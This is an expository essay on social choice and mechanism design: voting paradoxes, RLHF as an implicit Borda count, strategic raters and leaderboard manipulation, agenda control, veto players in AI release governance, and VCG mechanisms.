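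Strategic voting is harder for people who know little about the other voters or the rule. Conitzer and colleagues warn that designers often cannot guarantee that voters will lack this knowledge, just as they cannot guarantee a computer's security by keeping its design secret. When people vote strategically, those who are well informed and organised gain most, and ballots become less reliable evidence of what people want. Where money can change hands, payments can sometimes make honest voting worthwhile.

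### What the theorems mean for democracy

Riker argued in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that election results do not reveal a will of the people, because reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots and an observer usually cannot tell whether manipulation produced the winner. He still defended elections because they let citizens remove officials from office, but he thought citizens could expect little more from democracy.

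The economist Amartya Sen saw Arrow's theorem as a result about missing information. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, he argued that rankings leave out how much people gain or lose and how badly off they are. If three people are dividing a cake and each wants as much as possible, two can always outvote the third and take part of that person's share, even if the third already has the least. Sen did not think comparing people's gains and losses required great precision. For example, the Great Fire of Rome was clearly bad overall, even if Nero enjoyed it.

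A common reply to Riker is that cycles seem rare in practice. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4 per cent. That overall rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because three options and a very large electorate would produce a cycle about 8.8 per cent of the time if every ranking were equally likely, although the chance rises with more options. Better evidence comes from large electorates, where researchers have found very few cycles. Cycles seem more common in small bodies such as parliaments. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that almost none were real cycles.

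This undermines Riker's claim that democratic politics is chaotic. It does less to undermine his point that different rules can produce different results, since this can happen even without a cycle. The Borda count, for example, can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Sen's reading holds up better, although people can still exaggerate when asked for richer information.

### One model, many judges

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train one model on many people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. In constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides much of the training instead, but someone still has to choose the principles.

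Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it when people disagree. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers, and developers combine the rankings by an explicit voting rule and train the reward model on the result.

Ordinary RLHF already contains a voting rule, though few developers chose it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer y to answer z is

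P(y ≻ z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the score. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each answer, the best fit makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. That is the Borda count. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that divide opinion.

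RLHF also inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies. Suppose three raters prefer answer R to answer D and two prefer D to R, so R wins. Now add a paraphrase of D that everyone likes slightly less than the original. R gets 6 points and D gets 7, so D wins, although R still beats each of the others by 3 to 2. This matters in practice because language models produce paraphrases easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but someone has to define "close".

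Cycles cause a different difficulty, because a reward model's scores always put answers in a single order. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if there are no cycles. They also proved that, with at least three raters, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. The second result assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a certain family of distributions, so it does not measure how often real raters produce cycles.

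Cycles do appear when performance measures replace voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on accuracy, speed, output length and similar measures, and found at least one cycle in 51 of 57 test subjects. The search covered many combinations of models and measures, which made it easier to find at least one cycle in a subject.

One response is to train a model towards a maximal lottery, so that it varies its answers when no single answer wins. Halpern and colleagues report that this method, Nash learning from human feedback, has close to the smallest possible worst-case loss of welfare when each rater makes a single comparison. Another is to collect more information from each rater. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, which is impossible with only one.

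Some failures come from the reward model rather than the voting rule. The Borda count respects unanimity, but a reward model must score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers it.

### Raters who vote strategically

Raters who understand how a developer combines their judgements may try to steer the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters who each care about a different quality. A balanced answer is worth ½ to each rater. A one-sided answer is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. A method that maximises total welfare picks the balanced answer, because its total is 1 and the one-sided answer's is ¾. If the first rater pretends to dislike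 the second quality, the balanced answer's apparent total falls to ½ and the method picks the one-sided answer. The first rater gains ¼ and the second loses ½.

In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. But preventing manipulation can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that any strategyproof method with k raters will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1 per cent with 100 raters. They propose a compromise based on the median of the raters' estimated preferences. Under added assumptions about the available behaviours, raters gain little by lying to this method when there is plenty of data, and its welfare approaches the best possible as both the data and the number of raters grow.

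*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds that more methods are strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, if each person's preferences are assumed to be a weighted sum of known features. One such method holds a separate vote on each prompt and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person, is also strategyproof, and a single trained model can reproduce or closely approach its average effects. Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof only in the limiting case where people choose the answer they prefer without random error.

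Random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group strongly prefers one outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern did not arise in the data Wojtowicz and colleagues studied on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and they found only limited losses. This suggests the worst cases may be uncommon, though some people in the chatbot data still fared worse than they would have if the model had chosen at random.

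Public rankings of models are also open to manipulation. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leaderboard Hacking* with more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. The ranking uses the same statistical model as ordinary RLHF and behaves like a Borda count. Simulated strategic votes amounting to about a tenth of the total raised some models by up to 20 places, and less than 2 per cent were enough to raise models by two or three places. The experiment tested rankings, not training, and the strategic votes were simulated, but it shows that manipulation can work on real preference data as well as in worst-case proofs.

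*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists possible defences, including less manipulable voting rules and questions that draw more information from raters. These measures can make manipulation harder or less rewarding, but Gibbard's theorem implies that they cannot rule it out in general.

### Who is consulted

All these limits would remain even if a developer consulted everyone its model affects, and in practice developers consult far fewer people. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements come from a very small pool of raters, who sometimes work for the developer. Outsiders often cannot check how a developer chose its raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its Gemini models from 2023 and 2024 gave little information about this.

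The choice of answers shown to raters matters as much as the choice of raters. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' English answers consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression and fitted only 41 per cent of the preferences. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers included one reflecting traditional values, so raters often could not choose one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent, an improvement that no theorem rules out.

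OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a broader consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on contested subjects. Their preferences agreed about 80 per cent of the time with an OpenAI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Participants had to read English, and OpenAI selected the prompts.

OpenAI decided who took part, what they ranked and what to do with the results. This did not make it a dictator in Arrow's sense, because such a dictator is one of the voters. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It kept the final decision because people judging one prompt at a time may not consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. A better voting rule would not have given the participants more power, because their votes were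 only advice.

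## How agendas and vetoes decide outcomes

A group with the same members, preferences and voting rule can reach different decisions depending on who chooses the options and the order of votes, and whose consent a change requires. For example, the three directors must release a model (R), delay it (D) or restrict it to approved users (X). Majorities of them prefer R to D, D to X, and X to R, so the order of votes can determine which option wins.

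### The order of the votes

Suppose the chair puts R against D and then the winner against X. The directors vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for the policy they prefer of the two on the ballot. R beats D 2 to 1, and X then beats R 2 to 1.

Under sincere voting, the policy introduced last always wins this kind of contest, because the only policy in the cycle that could beat it loses in the first round. For example, D would have beaten X, but R had already eliminated D. A chair who wants X to win therefore only has to introduce it last.

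Director 1 ranks the policies R-D-X, so X is the worst result for Director 1, who can do better by working backwards. If R wins the first vote, it will lose to X in the second. If D wins the first vote, it will beat X. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between X and D, although the ballot lists R and D. Director 1 should vote for D, which then wins with Director 2's support.

Political scientists call this sophisticated voting. It changes which order the chair should choose, but the chair keeps power over the outcome because each policy still wins under one of the three orders.

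| Policy introduced last | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | D |
| D | D | R |
| R | R | X |

*Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2014) reviews a 1989 experiment in which Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt tested the same cycle and agenda. Their committees had nine members, three with each ranking. At the first meeting, none of the 24 people in Director 1's position looked ahead. When members kept the same preferences across meetings, the committees reached the sophisticated result in all ten cases, even if nobody had told them what the others wanted. When the experimenters reshuffled preferences at every meeting, committees reached that result only if everyone's preferences were public.

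Most boards do not vote on the same question repeatedly, so an agenda-setter may well face inexperienced voters. Michael Levine and Charles Plott took advantage of this when their flying club asked them to devise an orderly voting procedure for choosing a new fleet of aircraft. They found out roughly what the other members wanted and designed an agenda to produce the fleet they themselves preferred. The club chose that fleet, although another option was the Condorcet winner, meaning it would have beaten each alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

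Plott and Levine then ran experiments with committees of 21 people, who knew only their own preferences and could discuss them only in general terms. A model of how such people vote correctly predicted the result of every agenda but one. The exception was the only committee allowed to take a straw vote on later choices, and it picked the Condorcet winner. One committee is weak evidence, but it suggests that a straw vote is an easy defence against a manipulative chair. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine wrote that controlling the agenda could be enough to control a decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew the limits of those circumstances.

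### Policies with several dimensions

A release policy usually has more than one feature. Suppose the directors must now choose two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how openly to release the model and one for how closely to monitor its users. Director 1's ideal is 4 for openness and 4 for monitoring, or (4, 4). Director 2's is (10, 4) and Director 3's is (4, 10). Each director prefers policies closer to their own ideal.

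Whatever policy the board adopts, a majority will prefer a different one. If the policy is not on the line through two directors' ideal points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so those two directors, a majority of the three, will want the change. A policy would be safe from change only if it lay on all three such lines, but the lines form a triangle and have no point in common.

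In 1967, Plott identified when a policy can withstand every alternative in a majority vote. If the number of voters is odd and their ideal points all differ, the policy must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs with ideal points on exactly opposite sides of it. Any change then pleases at most one member of each pair and displeases the voter in the middle, so it falls short of a majority. Game theorists call the set of undefeated policies the core. A small shift in one voter's ideal point can break this symmetry and leave the core empty.

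McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that if the core is empty, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he reached a similar result under weaker assumptions about preferences and noted that an agenda can even lead to a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative. The directors need only three votes to reach such a policy.

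| Vote | New policy | Distance from Director 1's ideal | Distance from Director 2's ideal | Distance from Director 3's ideal | Directors in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 5) | 1.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | |
| First | (8, 8) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 and 3 |
| Second | (8, 1) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 1 and 2 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 4.2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 and 3 |

Two directors gain from each change, yet all three finish further from their ideals than they began.

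McKelvey's theorem shows that such an agenda exists, but not that anyone will find it or that voters will follow it. The agenda setter must know the voters' preferences and stop anyone else from making proposals. If any director could propose (5, 5) again after the third vote, it would pass unanimously. The voters must also vote without looking ahead to later rounds. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that it is much easier to steer votes towards the centre of the voters' ideal points than away from it, so they expected most plausible agendas to end near the centre.

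### The Fiorina–Plott committees

Many political scientists took McKelvey's result to mean that anything could happen when the core was empty. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott 1978) reports experiments that could test this. Each of 65 five-member committees had to choose a point on a blackboard, and different points paid different members the most. Every committee started from a point that paid all its members poorly. Any member could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and this continued until a majority voted to adjourn.

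In 50 of the committees, the members' preferences produced a core with a single point. Seven of the 40 committees in the first series chose exactly that point, as did three of the ten in the second. Most of the others came close. In the second series, the core was at (61, 69) and the average result was (60, 72). Of the 16 theories Fiorina and Plott compared, the core predicted the results best. Committees playing for small sums were more erratic, which led the researchers to question psychological experiments whose subjects had little at stake.

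For the other 15 committees, the experimenters moved one member's favourite point slightly, which left the core empty. The results still clustered in much the same way. Palfrey considers this perhaps the most important finding, because it suggests that a small change in preferences produces a small change in results, even when the theory has an equilibrium before the change but not after it.

Committees sometimes choose a fair outcome over the core. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller later designed an experiment in which the core differed from an outcome that gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eight of ten three-person committees chose the fair outcome and two chose the core. Members may have cared about fairness, or they may have ignored small differences in their own payoffs. The second possibility would also explain the near misses in the original experiment.

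Fiorina and Plott's results also depended on how meetings ended. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a meeting stopped once a proposal had defeated five rivals. That rule would have changed 17 of the 40 results in Fiorina and Plott's first series, assuming members behaved the same way.

### Stability from rules

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle offered a reason why legislatures are more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. Legislators can rarely propose whatever change they like, because committees have jurisdiction over particular subjects and amendment rules limit how others may alter a committee's bill. A policy is a structure-induced equilibrium if it can survive every challenge the rules allow, even if a majority would prefer an alternative that no one is allowed to propose.

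Suppose the board assigns openness to one committee and monitoring to another, and bars any proposal that changes both. Directors 1 and 3 want openness at 4, and Directors 1 and 2 want monitoring at 4, so the board settles on (4, 4). Directors 2 and 3 would both prefer (7, 7), but nobody may propose it. Director 3 votes against more openness alone, and Director 2 votes against more monitoring alone. The policy is stable, but it is exactly what Director 1 wanted, so Directors 2 and 3 have good reason to object to how the board divided the issues between committees.

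A committee has more power if the board can only accept or reject its proposals. Suppose openness is currently 0 and only Director 2 may propose a new figure. Directors 1 and 3 want 4, so they prefer any figure below 8 to 0. Director 2, who wants 10, can propose a little under 8 and win. If openness were already 6, the other two would accept only a lower figure, so Director 2 would propose nothing. The worse the fallback is for the other voters, the more the proposer can get from them. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out this logic in 1978.

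Eavey and Miller also tested this. Proposers did better than they would have under open debate, but they offered the others much more than the theory predicted. In theory, letting a proposer make several offers instead of one should weaken the proposer, but it made no clear difference, possibly because members could argue and haggle throughout. Palfrey compares the results to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers they consider too low, so proposers learn not to offer too little.

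The power to end a meeting can matter as much as the power to make proposals. In *Stopping rules for majority voting*, Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018) repeated the Fiorina–Plott experiment with 49 groups, by computer and without discussion. They compared three ways of ending the meeting. In one, the member whose ideal point was furthest from the core decided alone when to end it. The table gives average results for the groups that had a core.

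| What ended the meeting | Distance from the core | Distance from that member's ideal | Rounds of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority vote | 7.7 | 134.9 | 7.8 |
| A 15-minute limit | 22.6 | 131.7 | 11.7 |
| That member's decision | 52.7 | 80.0 | 32 |

Giving one member control over adjournment clearly moved results towards the outcome that member preferred. But members who kept their groups voting longer, in one case for 98 rounds, did no better than those who stopped early.

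Two of the predictions failed. With a time limit, the first person to propose should wait until the last seconds and then offer their own ideal point, so that the others must accept it or keep a poor starting point. Only one person tried this, and three of the other four voted the proposal down even though this left them worse off. One of the three called the tactic "utterly repulsive". In groups without a core, the member who controlled adjournment should have been able to hold out for their own ideal point, but these groups finished further from that member's ideal point than groups with a core did.

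Shepsle's equilibrium also lasts only as long as people follow the rules, and Riker argued that losers have reason to change them. Sometimes people break the rules instead. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) describes how the minority party in the US House of Representatives used to block business by refusing to answer when the clerk called their names, so that too few members counted as present. In 1890 Speaker Thomas Reed had the clerk count them anyway. House rules gave him no such power, but a majority supported him, and within weeks the House changed its rules to allow this.

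### Veto players

Many decisions need the consent of several bodies. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls each one a veto player, an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. The American president and the two chambers of Congress are veto players, as are the parties in a coalition government. The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player would accept in its place. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how open a system is to change.

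Suppose a developer has released a model to a small group of testers, which counts as 2 on a scale from 0 (nobody has access) to 10 (everyone does). Each veto player accepts any policy that is closer to its ideal than 2. The next table adds the veto players one at a time.

| Veto player added | Its ideal | Policies that all would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 9 | Above 2, up to 10 |
| Board | 5 | Between 2 and 8 |
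| Outside evaluator | 7 | Between 2 and 8 |
| Regulator | 3 | Between 2 and 4 |
| Security agency | 1 | None |

Adding a veto player can only shrink the winset or leave it unchanged. The evaluator makes no difference because it would accept everything that the executives and the board both accept. The size of the winset therefore depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as on how many players there are. The executives and the security agency would deadlock even without the other three, because one wants a wider release and the other a narrower one.

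Tsebelis adds a third factor, the cohesion of collective veto players. If all three directors shared Director 1's ideal of (4, 4), the board would accept no change from that policy. A divided board starting from (4, 4) would accept (7, 7), because Directors 2 and 3 could form a majority. Members who disagree can form different majorities, so a divided body generally accepts a wider range of changes than a united one.

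Laboratory evidence supports part of this account. Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000) explain in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* that requiring majorities in two chambers makes a core more likely to exist, even where a single chamber would have none. Gary Miller and colleagues tested such a core in 1996 and, according to Dougherty and colleagues, found that it predicted decisions well. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson tested another kind of obstacle, a fee charged to every committee member whenever a proposal passed. The fee should in theory make more policies stable, but it scattered the results of committees that already had a core, and some of these committees never left a starting point that was bad for everyone.

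In a 1999 study of western Europe, Tsebelis found fewer significant labour laws where the governing parties were further apart. This fits the theory, but countries differ in many other ways, and researchers have to estimate what each party wanted. *Veto players in presidential regimes* points out that models of this kind estimate the probability of a change and do not identify which policy will replace the old one. A large winset does not guarantee change, because the veto players may fail to agree on one of the many policies they would all accept.

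### Approvals, halts and two kinds of error

Tsebelis does not assume that stability is good. Stability protects a desirable status quo, such as established civil rights, but it also protects a bad one, and it is dangerous when a sudden shock calls for a quick response. Vetoes over an AI model can likewise help or harm. If a safety officer, the board and a regulator must all agree to any change in a model's status, any one of them can block the release of a dangerous model. But if the model has already been released, any one of them can keep it on the market, because withdrawing it also requires unanimous consent.

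The opposite design lets each of the three order a halt alone. A single objection stops the model under this design, just as it does when all three must approve, but the two designs differ when someone does nothing. If the regulator has a backlog, a model that needs its approval has to wait, while a model that it can only halt stays in use. If all three must agree to lift a halt, one stubborn official can turn a false alarm into a long shutdown. A halt that expires after a month unless a majority renews it would make a long shutdown less likely, but it could also put a dangerous model back into use before anyone had fixed it.

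Reviewers can err by allowing a dangerous release or needlessly delaying a safe one. Suppose each reviewer independently objects to 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. These invented figures illustrate how the rule for combining objections affects the likelihood of each error.

| Rule | Dangerous models allowed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
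| Any one of three can stop a model | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must object | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring a majority of three reviewers to approve a release lets through fewer dangerous models and blocks fewer safe ones than relying on a single reviewer. Giving each of the three a veto reduces dangerous releases much further, but blocks more than a quarter of safe models. The better rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each error does. If one model in ten is dangerous, individual vetoes are better when a dangerous release does more than about 23 times as much harm as a needless delay. The ratio could easily be far higher for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably would not be for one that occasionally gives bad cooking advice.

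James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a similar trade-off for constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As Hersch and Houser summarise it, unanimity best protects individuals from harm that others might impose on them, but it makes decisions very hard to reach. Dictatorship makes decisions easy to reach but protects individuals least, and no rule is best in every situation.

The 0.8 per cent figure also depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same report from the developer, they may all miss the same danger. If they always reached the same conclusion, the three together would let through 20 per cent of dangerous models, as many as one reviewer alone. Giving the existing reviewers their own access to the model could then prevent more dangerous releases than adding a fourth reviewer with a veto.

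## Rules that make people reveal what they know

Reviewers who all rely on a developer's own report may all miss the same danger, which the developer may have good reason to leave out. Economists call this adverse selection, the problem of making good decisions when players may misreport what only they know. It differs from moral hazard, which concerns conduct that others cannot observe. Mechanism designers look for rules that make honesty each player's best choice, and they call a mechanism with such rules incentive compatible.

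### Alice, Bob and the energy authority

In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) describes an authority that must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice mainly wants convenience and Bob mainly wants safety. Both care little about the future in state 1 and a great deal in state 2. Alice and Bob know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
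|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants a source that both consumers rank first or second. Its social choice rule therefore picks oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob which state it is. It will choose oil if both say state 1, choose gas if both say state 2, and toss a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always says state 2. Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always says state 1. The authority therefore always tosses the coin, and it makes the wrong choice half the time.

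Maskin's solution is to have Alice choose a row and Bob a column, at the same time, in this table:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice: Bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Left is Bob's dominant strategy, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice expects him to play Left, so she chooses between oil and nuclear power. She prefers oil and plays Top, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is Alice's dominant strategy, because she prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal. Bob expects her to play Bottom, so he chooses between nuclear power and gas. He prefers gas and plays Right, so the outcome is gas.

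The authority gets the right energy source in both states without learning the state directly. Asking Alice and Bob failed because it gave them a choice between oil and gas, which each ranks the same way in both states. Under the rules in the table, they choose between other pairs. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in state 1 and nuclear power to oil in state 2, so her choice between those two reveals the state. The mechanism needs coal and nuclear power as options even though neither is ever the outcome.

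### Which goals a mechanism can reach

A mechanism of this kind, in which every Nash equilibrium produces an outcome the social choice rule prescribes, can exist only if the rule has a property now called Maskin monotonicity. If a monotonic rule picks an outcome in one state, it must also pick that outcome in any other state where nobody has lowered it relative to any alternative. The energy authority's rule passes this test. It can drop oil in state 2 because Alice ranks oil above coal and nuclear power in state 1 but below them in state 2.

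A small change to the example shows why the property is necessary. Bob now ranks the energy sources nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice ranks them gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2. The authority now wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, although neither consumer ranks oil lower against any other source in state 2 than in state 1.

Any mechanism with an equilibrium that produces oil in state 1 also has one that produces oil in state 2, because the same strategies are an equilibrium in both states. Bob has no new reason to change his strategy in state 2, since his ranking is the same. Alice would change hers only to get gas, the one source she prefers to oil. But she also prefers gas to oil in state 1, so if changing her strategy could get her gas, the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium there.

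Familiar voting rules fail the test. The Nobel prize committee's 2007 background paper on mechanism design gives an example with seven voters, whose options are renamed here as release (R), delay (D) and restrict (X). Three voters rank them R-D-X, two rank them D-R-X and two rank them X-D-R. Under plurality rule, R wins because it has the most first places. The last two voters then decide that X is the worst option and switch to D-R-X. No voter has lowered R, and these two have raised it, yet D now wins by four first places to three. No mechanism can therefore guarantee the plurality winner in every Nash equilibrium. The Borda count fails in the same way.

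Monotonicity alone does not guarantee that a mechanism exists. Maskin proved that one does exist if there are at least three players and the rule also satisfies a condition called no veto power, which requires the rule to accept any outcome that everyone except perhaps one player ranks first. The condition holds when players are dividing up goods, because each wants the largest share and so no two rank the same division first. It would not hold for a safety rule that lets one regulator block a release that everyone else wants most. A suitable mechanism may still exist in that case, but Maskin's theorem does not guarantee it.

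A third player helps because the mechanism has to penalise anyone who departs from the equilibrium. If only Alice and Bob take part and their reports conflict, the authority may be unable to tell which one is lying. With three players, it can more easily identify the one whose report differs from the other two.

### The revelation principle

A mechanism can involve sealed bids, several rounds of offers or years of haggling, so nobody could find the best one by checking them all. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, in which each player simply reports their private information, or type. According to the principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of an incentive-compatible direct mechanism in which everyone reports honestly.

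To see why, suppose a regulator buys safety tests through a complicated bidding procedure. In equilibrium, a developer whose costs are 4 bids 7, and one whose costs are 5 bids 8. The regulator then hires a clerk to bid for the developers. Each developer tells the clerk its costs, and the clerk enters the bid that a developer with those costs would have made.

A developer with costs of 4 could claim costs of 5, and the clerk would then bid 8. But the developer could have bid 8 under the old procedure, and it bid 7 because no other bid would have served it better, so it cannot gain by lying to the clerk. If every developer is honest, the clerk enters the same bids as before, and the regulator buys the same tests at the same prices. The argument works for any mechanism, because a lie only makes the clerk take an action that the player could have taken before and chose not to.

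The principle is most useful for proving that a goal cannot be reached. If no direct mechanism with honest reports can reach it, no other mechanism can reach it in equilibrium. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) describes a version that also covers hidden actions, in which a mediator collects everyone's reports and then recommends an action to each person. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the principle to AI agents when the designer knows neither their preferences nor their capabilities.

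The first of the principle's three important limits is that it guarantees honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be others. In a double auction, for example, a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the buyer's is higher. The prize committee cites research showing that this game has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best that any mechanism could achieve to no trade at all. Maskin responded to this problem with his work on mechanisms whose equilibria are all acceptable.

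A direct mechanism may also be hard to run, because the clerk has to know how every type of developer would have bid. The committee treats direct mechanisms as a mathematical tool rather than a description of real institutions.

Finally, the clerk has to be trustworthy. In Myerson's model, a mediator hears each report in confidence, and Myerson shows that a leak can destroy the incentive to be honest. To admit to low costs, a developer must also believe that the regulator will not use the admission against it later.

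### Paying for honest answers

If players can pay or receive money, a mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy without making anyone a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out if each player's gains have a value in money that does not depend on how rich the player is. William Vickrey had the basic idea in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in the early 1970s, so economists call these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

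Suppose three developers are considering a shared testing centre that costs 12. Each reports what the centre is worth to it, and a sponsor builds it if the reports add up to more than 12. Each developer then pays 12 minus the total the other two reported. The table shows what happens if all three report honestly.

| Developer | Value of the centre | Total reported by the others | Payment | Net gain |
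|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Honesty is best for A whatever the others report, because A's own report affects whether the sponsor builds the centre but not what A pays for it. If A reports 20 instead of 6, it still pays 3. If it reports 2, the total falls to 11, the sponsor builds nothing and A loses its gain of 3. If the others reported only 5 between them, a report of 20 would make A pay 7 for a centre worth 6 to it, and an honest report would prevent this.

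The developers pay only 6 in total, so the sponsor has to cover the other 6. Other versions of the mechanism add charges that reduce the deficit, but these can collect too much and leave a surplus. The prize committee points out that sharing the surplus among the participants would destroy their incentive to be honest, and wasting it would be inefficient.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a mechanism can balance its budget if honesty only has to be each player's best choice on average, given what players believe about one another. Some players would then prefer not to take part, so membership has to be compulsory. If a project needs everyone's voluntary agreement, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. The committee suggests this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French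 villages, which required unanimity. Farming productivity also grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800, although the voting rule can be only part of the explanation.

VCG mechanisms are also vulnerable to collusion, because a dominant strategy protects a mechanism against players acting alone but not against groups. Suppose A and B agree to add 3 each to their reports for the testing centre. A's exaggeration doesn't benefit A, but it lowers B's payment from 2 to −1, so B receives 1. B's exaggeration lowers A's payment from 3 to 0. A and B each gain 3, C gains 6 without doing anything, and the sponsor's bill rises from 6 to 18.

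The same weakness affects auctions. In Vickrey's auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When there are several items, each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. Suppose a testing centre auctions two slots. C needs both and values the pair at 10, while A and B each need one slot and value it at 3. If all bid honestly, C wins and pays 6. If A and B both bid 10, they win. Each pays nothing, because the other bidders' winning bids would total 10 with or without it. A single developer could do the same by registering under two names.

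*The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) lists both tricks among the weaknesses of VCG mechanisms, along with low or zero revenue. This auction would raise no revenue even without the tricks if A and B really valued their slots at 10. Collusion is also a problem in many auctions that don't use VCG, and *Bidder collusion* (2006) describes it as probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue.

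### Why private information earns a rent

Even when players act alone, getting them to be honest usually requires giving something up. Myerson illustrates this with a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own value and considers the other's two possible values equally likely. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets a price halfway between them.

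A seller who values the object at $0 and admits it receives $10 from one type of buyer and $50 from the other, or $30 on average. If this seller claims a value of $80, the first type of buyer does not buy, but the second pays $90, for an average of $45, so the seller lies. The buyer who values the object at $100 has the same incentive to claim a value of $20.

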